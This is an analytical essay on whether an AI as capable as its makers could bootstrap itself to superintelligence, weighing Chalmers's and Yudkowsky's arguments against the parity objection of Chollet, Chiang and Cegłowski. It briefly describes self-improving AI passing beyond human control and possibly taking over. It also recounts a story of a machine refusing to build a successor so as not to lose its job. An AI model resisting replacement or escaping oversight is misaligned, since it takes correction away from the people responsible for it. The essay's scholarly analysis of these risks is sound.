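# Can a human-equivalent AI make itself smarter than people? The bootstrap argument and the parity objection

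## The question: what an AI as intelligent as its makers could do next

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is intellectual work that aims to build machines capable of intellectual work. A machine that became good enough at this research could help improve machines, including itself. This is called self-improvement, in which a system raises its own abilities by changing itself or by building a more capable successor. In recursive self-improvement, each gain also makes the system better at producing the next one. Many writers expect this process to end in superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond that of the most intelligent human.

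The dispute is about human equivalence, the level at which an AI's intellectual abilities match a person's. The term is vague until we specify which person. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets the bar for human-level AI at the average human, who has never designed an AI and probably couldn't. The question of what such an AI could do next is sharper if the person is one of its makers, a capable AI researcher.

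1. An AI that rises from below its makers' level to above it passes, at some moment, through equality with them.
2. At that moment it has the abilities they have, and no others.
3. People with those abilities have not redesigned their own minds to be more intelligent.
4. So equal intelligence does not by itself explain how the AI would get past the point of equality. Something else has to carry it further, or it stops there.

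None of the first three steps is secure. Step 1 may fail because an AI may be far better than its makers at recall and far worse at judgement, and so never match them at everything at once. The words "no others" in step 2 are doubtful because the machine is a program, which someone can copy and edit. Step 3 depends on what counts as redesign, since people do study, take notes and build computers.

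### Good's machine starts above the line

The classic source is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

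The argument relies heavily on the definition, which assumes from the start that the machine is better at design than its makers. A machine that merely equals its makers can design what they could design, which is a machine like itself. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) makes this point explicitly in *Self-improving AI*. If people can build an artificial mind equal to their own, that mind can build another equal, and this could continue forever without any machine being smarter than the last. It does not follow that either the people or the machine can improve themselves without limit.

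Good did suggest, in one sentence, how to get from a machine as intelligent as a person to one that is more intelligent. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good conceded that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build it could have ultraintelligence for double the cost. He gave no argument for the figure. Oddly, his suggestion also relies on people paying for more hardware rather than on the machine improving itself.

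In Good's earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the machine has more to do. The builders start with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they reach that of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, "the baby Newton and better". They educate this machine, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. A grown Newton is near the top of the human range, so this version of the argument starts close to superhuman intelligence, and Good still expected an explosion in science from there. He allowed that machines might have a ceiling below gifted people, in which case he would look to specially bred men and women for the explosion, but he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists.

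Other writers took the step just as quickly. According to the timeline in Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Good wrote in 1959 that a "good enough" machine could start designing a better one. The puzzle is how good it would have to be. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge saw "little doubt" that if people can build a machine equal to a human, they can build more intelligent beings shortly afterwards. Critics understand the argument the same way. Maciej Cegłowski's mocking summary in *Superintelligence*, on Idle Words, is that a computer stops needing people's help to design better versions of itself as soon as it reaches human level.

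The mathematician John von Neumann is a partial exception. In a 1949 lecture, which Muehlhauser also quotes, he proposed that automata below a critical size can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build automata more complex than themselves. But he was talking about complexity, and a machine could grow more complex without growing more intelligent.

### Four ways of being smarter

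"Smarter" can mean thinking faster, thinking better, having more thinkers or knowing more. A machine could equal its makers in one of these and be far ahead in another, so anyone who says that an AI is as smart as its makers needs to specify which sense they mean.

Hall estimated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same price would work 1,000 times as fast as a person. It could read an average book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes, and produce a human lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. This assumes that hardware doubles in speed every year. If it doubled every two years, the gain would be 32-fold. A person can do all of these things too, but more slowly.

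Vinge calls a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman", and keeps "strong superhumanity" for one that thinks better. He asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. Anders Sandberg (1997), in a mailing-list message titled *Re: Genius dogs*, made the same distinction between finding good solutions and solving many problems in a given time. Speeding up a mind improves only the second, so a dog copied into a computer remains a dog even if it lives for millennia. The example suggests that speed won't get a mind past a limit on its abilities, but it doesn't show whether human researchers are already close to such a limit. A researcher with a thousand years to work on AI would presumably get further than one with forty.

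Speed can also run away by itself. Chalmers quotes a calculation that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work as the designers experience them, and that human-equivalent AIs take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

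$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years},$$

after which speed is, on paper, infinite. Physics rules out the infinity, and Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete. But nobody in the calculation gets any better at thinking. The designers are no abler at the end than at the beginning, which is why Chalmers treats a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as logically independent.

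Adding more thinkers is another kind of gain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a mind composed of many smaller ones a collective superintelligence, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence*. Such a mind does best on work that can be divided into parts, and plenty of work can't be. In the guide's example, someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. The number of thinkers matters because AI researchers work in teams, so a machine equal to one researcher would need many copies, or a good deal more speed, to take over a laboratory's work.

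Knowledge is the one gain that people have plainly made for themselves. A physics student today can solve problems that defeated Newton's contemporaries, with much the same brain. Machines had an obvious early advantage in storing knowledge. Good estimated in 1965 that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and that a machine could already store that many. The hard part was recalling the right one. In his 1962 essay, he wrote that a machine with a vast store of information and only a little intelligence would be "fantastically useful" for information retrieval. It would also translate languages and write music at great speed, but gifted people would find most of the work uninspired.

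For his argument, Chalmers stipulates that a system does not become more intelligent just by running faster. If we treat numbers and knowledge the same way, the question is whether an AI could come to think better than its makers. Machines that think no better than their makers could still work faster, outnumber them and know more, so much depends on whether those advantages lead to better thinking. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom holds that the fast, collective and better-thinking forms of superintelligence could each eventually lead to the others.

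### Changing oneself and building a successor

Self-improvement can mean that a system changes itself, as a person does by studying, or that it builds a different, more capable system, as AI researchers are trying to do.

Step 3 of the puzzle, that people have not redesigned their own minds, is about self-change. Good's argument is mainly about building successors, and so is Chalmers's more careful version, in which each machine creates the next. The human record at building successors looks rather better, because the puzzle itself assumes that people have built a machine as intelligent as they are. We should compare our efforts to change our brains with the machine's efforts to change itself, and our AI research with its AI research. People's failure to redesign their own minds is not obviously evidence about how well machines would do at AI research.

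Building a better machine also calls for different motives than improving oneself. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to be out of a job. He answered that the machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment, until it had changed "out of all recognition". That answer works only if the machine counts the unrecognisable result as itself. The distinction is especially thin for software. A program that repeatedly replaces most of its own code ends up as a different program, and its history could be described either as self-improvement or as building a series of successors.

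### Why the answer matters

Self-improvement is a standard part of the story in which AI destroys humanity. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) describes this story in *AI will not want to self improve*, though he disputes its importance. Greater ability helps with almost any goal, so an AI that could improve itself would do so, and each improved AI would do the same until the result was superintelligent and beyond control. If progress paused at human level, people would have time to learn to manage AIs about as able as themselves. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace (2015) describes an argument that it would not pause, which she calls only "superficially plausible". On this argument, the brains of the slowest and the sharpest people are almost identical, so human intelligence must cover a narrow range of possible minds, and AI development will probably cross it "in a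 blink".

Views differ widely on how much warning people would get. Hall expected a slow start because he thought a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists would have to exist first. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AIs could potentially take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. In *The Age of AI Developing AI*, written for the Korean outlet iNews24, Jeong Seung-pil (2026) covers a September 2026 paper in which 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warned of an intelligence explosion that would squeeze years of progress into months, with human extinction as the most extreme outcome of losing control. Chris Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that the AI company Anthropic thinks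 laboratories, its own among them, should get ready to slow down together in case models start to build the next models themselves.

Enhancement (raising a person's mental ability by genetic, medical, educational or technical means) could be a safeguard if it lets people improve as fast as machines do. Vinge had hoped that linking people more closely with computers would be a clearly safer route, but he became unsure and worried that it would create "a rather sinister elite".

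The danger would remain even if a machine stopped improving at our level. Salib points out that people might build a dangerous superintelligence without any help from AIs.

There are three main positions on the puzzle. The bootstrap argument is that an AI as able as its makers can continue their work on itself and so surpass them. The parity objection is that equal intelligence should let people do to their own minds whatever it lets a machine do to its mind, so a machine with only our abilities should stall where we did. The writer Ted Chiang takes this approach in *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, asking what recursive self-improvement would look like in human beings. In the third position, the same parity implies that if the machine can make itself smarter, people can too. Hall defends a version of this position and expects machines that may be faster and have more capacity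 than we do but are not different in kind.

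## The case that a human-equivalent AI would surpass us

The simplest version of the bootstrap argument starts from the fact that the AI reached human equivalence because people kept improving it. The researchers did not have to become more intelligent to make each version better than the last. They ran more experiments, used more computing power and learned from what had gone wrong. If the latest version is as good at AI research as they are, it can work alongside them on the next one. The project then has more researchers than before, and it would be quite a coincidence if they ran out of improvements just as the AI reached human equivalence.

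*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also places the critical milestone at the point where AI systems can do the work of today's AI researchers. An AI that only equalled an average person would be little help in the laboratory, but the people who built it could still continue their work without it.

On this view, an AI with only its makers' abilities would lead to machines smarter than them by continuing the research that produced it. Researchers of roughly constant ability have built a long series of better machines, so their own intelligence doesn't determine the quality of what they build. The AI doesn't have to modify its own mind or have any insight that its makers lack. But the argument assumes that progress doesn't happen to stop at human level, and it doesn't establish how far beyond that level progress would go.

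### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers turned this line of thought into an explicit argument, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise they rejected. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls it the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal. Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion of Good's kind, and defines three levels:

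- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The argument then runs:

1. The equivalence premise: unless a defeater intervenes, AI will exist before long.
2. The extension premise: once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, unless a defeater intervenes.
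3. The amplification premise: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, unless a defeater intervenes.
4. So, unless a defeater intervenes, AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which is much more cautious than most people who expect an intelligence explosion. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers would therefore be wrong if people tried for centuries in good conditions to build AI+ and failed, but not if they could build it and chose not to.

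Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly by appeal to brain emulation, meaning a simulation of the brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would count as AI. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it faster. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, he gave this second argument a lesser role, because evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, and only planets that had such luck would have anyone on them to make the argument.

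In 2010 Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), describes it as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations. In any case, our puzzle assumes the equivalence premise, since it begins with a machine that has already reached human level.

### From equal to greater

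Good's reasoning applies only once a machine is already better than its makers, so it can't support the extension premise, which is that a machine equal to us would lead to one that surpasses us. As Chalmers defines his terms, this can be a big step, from an average person's intelligence to more than anyone's, which spans the upper half of the human range.

He supports it with the idea of an extendible method, a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If someone makes an AI by an extendible method, then by definition people will soon be able to extend the method and make a more intelligent one. That second AI might still fall short of the most intelligent human, but if the first already matches the best AI researchers, a small extension will be enough to surpass the most intelligent human. The argument therefore depends on whether the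 method that produces the first AI will be extendible.

Biological reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but there is no obvious way to extend it to produce greater intelligence. If we have better sex, Chalmers remarks, "it does not follow that our babies will be geniuses". Genetic engineering might change this. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because beyond a certain point, greater accuracy only brings the emulation closer to the original person.

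Three other methods look much more promising:

- **Programming.** Programmers can improve almost every program that anyone has ever written, usually in several respects.
- **Machine learning.** The builders can improve the learning algorithm, or let the system learn for longer.
- **Artificial evolution.** Here the builders breed programs through variation and selection, and they can improve the selection procedure or run it for more generations.

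In all three cases the builders have access to the process that determines how intelligent the result is, whereas parents mostly don't. Chalmers thinks that if the first human-level AI were an emulation, it would greatly help people find an extendible method.

Today's AI comes from machine learning, and people have been extending the method for more than a decade. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of the algorithms threefold. Together, these multiply to a roughly tenfold yearly increase in effective compute, the amount of computing adjusted for how well the algorithms use it. Most of the efficiency gains came from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. This is decent evidence that the method is extendible, though probably not easily, since spending has to grow 2.5-fold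 every year to keep up this pace. Genewein and colleagues also leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute will produce exponential or only linear growth in ability.

In Chalmers's argument for the extension premise, people make the improvements, and the AI need not contribute. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, whom Yampolskiy (2017) quotes in *The Singularity May Be Near*, objects that believers in the singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve one's intelligence to do it. As an example, Walsh cites Chalmers's sentence about improving the learning algorithm. But that sentence is about what "we" will be able to do to the algorithm, so the objection doesn't apply to it. Walsh's distinction is still a good one, and it matters much more for the amplification premise, where the machines have to do the designing.

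Some notation helps here. Let $I(x)$ be the intelligence of $x$, and let $D(x)$ be the intelligence of the best system that $x$ can design. People who have built their own equal have shown that

$$D(\text{people}) \ge I(\text{people}).$$

In Hall's endless line of equals, each mind can build another like itself but nothing better. The extension premise requires that we can design something more intelligent than ourselves. A machine that is our exact equal, including as a designer, can design something more intelligent than itself if and only if we can.

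Chalmers considers a few ways the premise could fail. People might be as intelligent as anything can be, or there might be no easy path from minds like ours to better ones. He finds this implausible, because it would be surprising if evolution had reached an upper limit so recently. Or much greater intelligence might be possible, but the most intelligent systems we can create might be just our equals. That also looks like a coincidence, though less of one if AIs learned only by imitating people, since human level would then be a natural place to stall. Learning by trial and error doesn't have this limitation, and Genewein and colleagues think the data AIs generate by acting in simulations and the real world could make up for a shortage of good training data.

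### From greater to far greater

Once a machine is more intelligent than its makers, Good's argument can begin, and Chalmers sets it out as a mathematical induction. Call the first AI+ $AI_1$ and its creator, which may be a person, $AI_0$. Let $\delta$ be the ratio of their intelligence, so that $\delta = 1.1$ if $AI_1$ is 10% more intelligent. Since $AI_0$ did in fact design $AI_1$,

$$D(AI_0) \ge I(AI_1) = \delta\, I(AI_0).$$

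The next step needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. $AI_1$ is $\delta$ times as intelligent as $AI_0$, so the best system it can design is at least $\delta$ times as intelligent as the best that $AI_0$ can design:

$$D(AI_1) \ge \delta\, D(AI_0) \ge \delta\, I(AI_1).$$

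So $AI_1$ can design an $AI_2$ at least $\delta$ times as intelligent as itself. By the same reasoning, $AI_2$ can design $AI_3$, and after $n$ generations the latest machine is at least $\delta^n$ times as intelligent as $AI_0$. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, on some measure where that makes sense, then gains of 10% per generation reach it in 49 generations.

The induction requires the proportionality thesis. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this series is more intelligent than its maker, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. The thesis could also fail because more intelligent systems are not always better designers.

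Chalmers's argument requires only that some type of system can keep producing better systems of the same type, for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, not that every possible mind can do so. He admits that he has no knockdown argument even for this weaker claim, and in his reply to commentators he was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on it.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that extendibility matters only for the step from AI to AI+, where a small amount is enough. He expects the machines to find new methods after that, as they become more intelligent.

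If intelligence isn't one measurable thing, we can restate the argument with a narrower ability, such as programming. Suppose that people can create systems that program better than they do, and that better programmers can create proportionately better programmers. Programming ability will then explode, absent defeaters. How much this matters depends on which other abilities improve with it, because a runaway gain in programming need not bring a comparable gain in science, let alone wisdom. Human equivalence is also less important in this version. A machine far below us overall could start the process if it could design systems better than itself, although Chalmers thinks that people are the clearest case of something with this capacity.

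When Chalmers spoke at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience suggested what may be a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Chalmers replied that no simple extension of teacher training obviously produces a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better need not have pupils who are 10% better. The capacity of the brain may also impose limits. Good's argument therefore works only if AI design differs from teaching, in that its methods can be extended to produce better designers and better designers produce proportionately better AI.

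### How the process could take four years

The induction has no dates in it. To get dates, Chalmers combines it with the speed explosion, in which speed doubles with every two years of work as the designers experience them. Suppose that each new generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last. If the first designers have an intelligence and a speed of 1, the process goes like this:

| Generation | Time taken to design it | Total time | Intelligence | Speed |
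|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 1.10 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 years | 1.21 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 months | 3.5 years | 1.33 | 8 |
| 10 | 34 hours | 3.996 years | 2.59 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2 minutes | 4 years, less 2 minutes | 6.73 | about 1 million |
| 49 | 0.2 microseconds | 4 years, less 0.2 microseconds | 107 | about 560 trillion |

The limit is four years, as in the speed explosion, but by then intelligence as well as speed has passed every finite level.

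The four-year limit comes entirely from the doubling of speed. It would be the same if each generation were 1% or 50% more intelligent than the last. If the machines never became faster, each generation would take two years, and all 49 would take 98 years. That might still count as an intelligence explosion, but we would have much more time to adjust to it.

The example also assumes that every 10% gain takes the same two years of work, so the designers' growing intelligence must exactly offset any increase in the problem's difficulty. And it assumes that the entire process speeds up along with the designers, so they never wait for a factory to make chips or an experiment to finish. By generation 49, the machines would have to design, build and test a new mind in less than a microsecond.

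*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) concentrates on this last assumption. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the term "generation time" for the time it takes to go once around the loop. If the generation time stays fixed, ability cannot become infinite by any finite date, no matter how quickly the improvements grow. If it shrinks towards zero fast enough, ability can become infinite by a finite date even with a constant improvement per generation. For example, adding one month of unavoidable waiting to each of Chalmers's generations prevents ability from becoming infinite by a finite date, and reaching 100 times human intelligence then takes about eight years instead of four.

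Eight years is still very fast, so the absurdity of infinity is no reason to dismiss the example. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in the infinity. Chalmers concludes only that speed and intelligence might approach their physical limits, and that human brains are probably nowhere near them.

### Yudkowsky's version: improving the improver

Chalmers's argument would apply to any designer, including people with a good enough method of enhancement. Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect machines to improve themselves more successfully than people have. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* and other essays from late 2008, he divides the causes of human achievement into levels. Natural selection built the brain. The brain's circuitry does the thinking, by methods its owner can't observe. People used their brains to invent methods of inquiry such as science, then to learn about things like gravity,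 and finally to solve practical problems like building a bridge.

People have improved the last three levels enormously, and each gain has helped with the next. But the brain's circuitry has stayed roughly the same for ten thousand years, even though inventing science changed how people used it. Yudkowsky (2013) writes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that people got the compounding benefits of agriculture, science and computers but couldn't use any of them to build larger brains, faster neurons or better neural algorithms.

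Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem for the AI, like writing a program that plays chess. But if the AI's own memory uses the old algorithm, it can switch to the new one and tackle the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky uses the word "recursion" for cases like this, where an AI's solution to a problem also improves how well the AI thinks.

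He compares it to a bond. If you spend the interest each year, your total return grows in a straight line, $y = mt$. If you use the interest to buy more bonds, the return depends on what you have already earned,

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = my,$$

and the growth is exponential. Yudkowsky doesn't think that equations like this describe a real self-improving AI. His point is that human history is a poor guide to a process with an extra feedback loop in it.

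His own examples show that the loop alone isn't enough. An optimising compiler translates programs into machine code that runs faster. Run on itself, it might become 20% faster. If it uses the time saved to look for more improvements, it might reach 24%, then 24.8%, but it will never get beyond 25%. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could revise its own rules of thumb, including the rules for revising rules. It became champion at the war game Traveller, with some help from Lenat in weeding out bad rules. Then it ran out of useful changes to make, and Lenat couldn't get it improving again.

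Yudkowsky explains the difference between stalling and exploding with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Whether the reaction grew depended on $k$, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. The reaction doubled every two minutes with $k$ at 1.0006, and would have died away at 0.9994. For an AI, $k$ is roughly the amount of further improvement that each improvement makes possible. It was below 1 for the compiler and EURISKO. Yudkowsky expects an AI that rewrites itself to either stall quickly or take off, because steady progress at a human pace would need $k$ to stay within a very narrow range.

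He agrees with the simplest version of the argument about the early stages. A new AI is a "baby" that would stall almost at once on its own, so its programmers push it along until it can make improvements large enough to lead to others. The argument does not require this threshold to be at human equivalence. As evidence that a mind can pass it, he points out that evolution, which has no insight, did not take longer and longer to produce each advance in hominid brains.

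The economist Robin Hanson, debating Yudkowsky, asked why only changes to a mind's architecture should count as recursive. People have repeatedly found new things they could deliberately improve, and each discovery helped with everything else, yet the growth rate has very rarely changed. Hanson also compared minds to cities. A city works well because people have got thousands of details right, so nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce one that is suddenly far better than the rest. He expects minds to improve gradually for the same reason. This seems a fair objection to an intelligence explosion that takes weeks, but it doesn't show that AI would stop at human level. Hanson himself expects that software may slowly become much more intelligent, collectively, than people.

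### What the premises establish, and what remains to be tested

If the extension premise holds, AI as intelligent as its makers will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, unless something stops the work. The AI needs no special ability for this, and people could do all the designing. If the proportionality thesis also holds, superintelligence follows. Neither premise implies that this will happen quickly. Chalmers allows decades for each step, and shorter estimates depend on further assumptions about speed and waiting. He thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, because people or machines may decide not to build the next generation.

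The record of machine learning supports the extension premise well, but no one can confirm the premise for human-level AI before such an AI exists. The proportionality thesis has weaker support. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on recursive self-improvement, treats it as an open question whether gains compound across generations, and warns that a few generations of gains would not establish sustained acceleration. AI researchers remain divided about intelligence explosions, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*.

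Yudkowsky's version also assumes that a mind with human ability could make good use of access to its own workings. EURISKO could modify itself but lacked human ability. People can't rewrite their brains, so their failure to do so is little evidence of what a system with both human ability and that access would achieve.

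## The parity objection: people have human intelligence and have not made themselves smarter

People have always had human-level intelligence, and most of them would probably like more of it. Yet nobody has redesigned their own brain to think better. The parity objection treats this as evidence about machines:

1. If human-level intelligence were enough for a mind to make itself smarter, people would have made themselves smarter.
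2. They have not.
3. So human-level intelligence is not enough.

The argument is valid and harder to rebut than it looks. It needs no definition of intelligence, because whatever ability makes the AI equal to us, we have it too. Billions of people, including the most gifted who ever lived, have had the chance to find a way for a human-level mind to make itself smarter. An AI equal to one of them would add only one more mind to the search.

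How much this proves depends on what "not enough" means. If human-level intelligence is never enough, however long the mind works, a human-equivalent AI will never make itself smarter than people. If it is only not enough to do this quickly, the AI may succeed in a few centuries, as we may. If it is not enough for one mind working alone, a large group of such AIs might still succeed.

The human record supports the two weaker claims much better than the strong one. In 1900 the same argument would have shown that human-level intelligence was not enough for powered flight. That was true in the sense that the Wright brothers also needed a light engine, but they flew three years later with the same kind of brain people had always had. AI research is only about seventy years old. The weaker claims are also compatible with the simplest bootstrap argument, in which the AI joins a team of researchers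 who already know how to improve it. They are more of a problem for anyone who expects a single program to become superintelligent within days.

### Operating on one's own talent

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a version of this objection in his 2016 talk on Idle Words. He said he can't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he is the greatest neurosurgeon ever, because brains are massively interconnected and have no such part. A fast takeoff requires some feature that the AI can optimise repeatedly to get better at self-improvement, and he thinks artificial minds may lack one too. He added that neural networks are opaque after training and can't be adjusted to make them better except by retraining them on more data.

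Cegłowski's argument goes further than observing that people have not improved themselves, because it offers a reason that would also apply to machines. But the exception for retraining is large. Retraining changes all the interconnected parts of a network at once, without anyone having to know what each part does. Developers have used it to make successive generations of AI more capable, and a surgeon has no comparable method. The argument therefore counts against an AI that tinkers with one part of its own mind, but much less against an AI that trains a successor.

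The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, agrees in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that people can't do this, but replies that it is one of the obvious ways in which people and AI systems might differ. The reasoning is the same as in Yudkowsky's memory example, except that the AI finds a more efficient way to do the arithmetic in its neural network, patches its own code and restarts. This example is a little weaker, since more efficient arithmetic makes a mind faster without making it think any better. An improved learning algorithm, which MIRI also mentions, would be a better example.

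Another of Cegłowski's arguments counts against the parity objection. The smartest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*, so he doubts that an intelligent AI would necessarily want to improve itself. If he is right, intelligent beings don't always do what they can, and step 1 needs more support for its premise that people would have made themselves smarter if they could. But lack of interest can't fully explain why people haven't done so, because many have wanted to be smarter and have worked hard at it.

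### Very intelligent people have not taken off

The average person may be below the level at which self-improvement becomes possible, so we could look at people far above the average. François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the Keras software for building neural networks, did this in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that if the brain determined a person's ability to solve problems, people with exceptionally high IQs would live lives far outside the normal range, solve problems that others had thought unsolvable, and take over the world. In practice they don't, and he concluded that our environment holds us back more than our brains do.

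Ted Chiang made a related argument in the *New Yorker* in March 2021. If recursive self-improvement worked in people, Chiang suggested, someone with an IQ of 100 would know how to raise it to 120, someone with an IQ of 120 would know how to reach the next level, and so on. Nobody has done this. One could claim that recursive improvement starts at a higher IQ, such as 300, but there would still be no proof of this.

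A threshold of 300 would explain why people have not made themselves smarter. But it is an awkward defence of the bootstrap argument, because an AI equal to us would be below the threshold too. People would have to raise it to the threshold, as they do in Chalmers's argument for the extension premise.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He limited himself to whether Chollet's arguments were valid, and didn't try to make the whole case for an explosion. On gifted people, his reply is that they are not very different from everyone else. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than normal or 10,000 times faster. It could not have contained much new machinery either, because of how sexual reproduction works. Suppose that some new mental ability needs ten genes, and that half the population has each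 of them. Then only

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

of people have the full set, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the parts. So complex abilities are either nearly universal in a species or absent from it, and the smartest and the slowest people are running much the same design.

Yudkowsky also argues that the limits of the smartest humans do not show what is impossible for other minds, just as the limits of the smartest chimpanzees do not show that humans can't walk on the Moon. No person, not even von Neumann, could have reinvented Go strategy alone and then beaten the world's best players, but the program AlphaGo Zero did so in three days by playing against itself.

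This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that minds can't be much more capable than ours, but it doesn't really answer the parity objection. An exactly human-equivalent AI is in the same narrow range as Einstein, and we can't tell from the wide space above that range how the AI would get there. AlphaGo Zero went straight past the human level using a learning method its makers gave it, rather than starting as the equal of a human Go player and then finding a way to improve.

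### Civilisations build AI, and individuals do not

Chollet's more important claim is that no individual will build superhuman AI. Billions of people, working over thousands of years and relying on books, mathematics, computers and the internet, may eventually manage it together. He argues that the resulting AIs won't be able to develop AI greater than themselves, "no more than any of us can". Chiang agrees that recursive self-improvement happens in civilisations and not in individuals. Cegłowski illustrates this with Intel's best chip designers, who he says would need centuries to make microchips again if they were stranded on a desert island. *Until Its Time Comes*, a response to Chiang's essay, mostly accepts his point about civilisations but rejects his conclusion, arguing that one mistaken assumption undermines the rest of his argument.

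Defenders of the bootstrap argument most need to answer this version, because it concerns building successors rather than brain surgery. A few dozen copies of an AI equal to one researcher may match a research team, but if the AI's makers are a whole civilisation, it is far from equalling them.

Yudkowsky responds that Chollet's argument needs a general premise that when civilisation puts a lot of effort into a problem, no single agent can get much further on its own. This is false for chess, as the computer Deep Blue showed, and for Go. It isn't even reliably true of people. Garry Kasparov once won a game against thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky infers that people combine their abilities rather inefficiently, presumably because speech connects brains so slowly. He asks what would make building AI an exception.

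Self-improvement may be harder in AI research than in Go. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate as much experience as it needs inside a computer. AI research needs expensive experiments, and its computers come from an enormous supply chain that no single mind is about to replace. An AI wouldn't have to replace it, though, because it would start with the libraries, the internet and the data centres already in place, much as a new employee does. The castaways on Cegłowski's island are as intelligent as they were at Intel, but they have lost everything around them. Their example is good evidence that intelligence is useless for some purposes without equipment, which the AI would have.

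Chollet also wrote that our brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky found this startling. He imagines researchers whose brains run 1,000 times as fast, in a virtual world where they can use computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50 rather than 1,000. He also guesses that giving today's researchers computers 1,000 times as fast would speed them up by at most a factor of 5. These are guesses, but Chollet would be right only if faster brains barely sped up progress, which is hard to believe.

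Behind Chollet's argument is a more radical doubt about whether general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method can do better than chance across all possible problems, and concludes that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human. Yudkowsky replies with an example about predicting coin flips. One predictor always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is perfect for one particular coin and poor for the others. Laplace's rule of succession learns from experience instead. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

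$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

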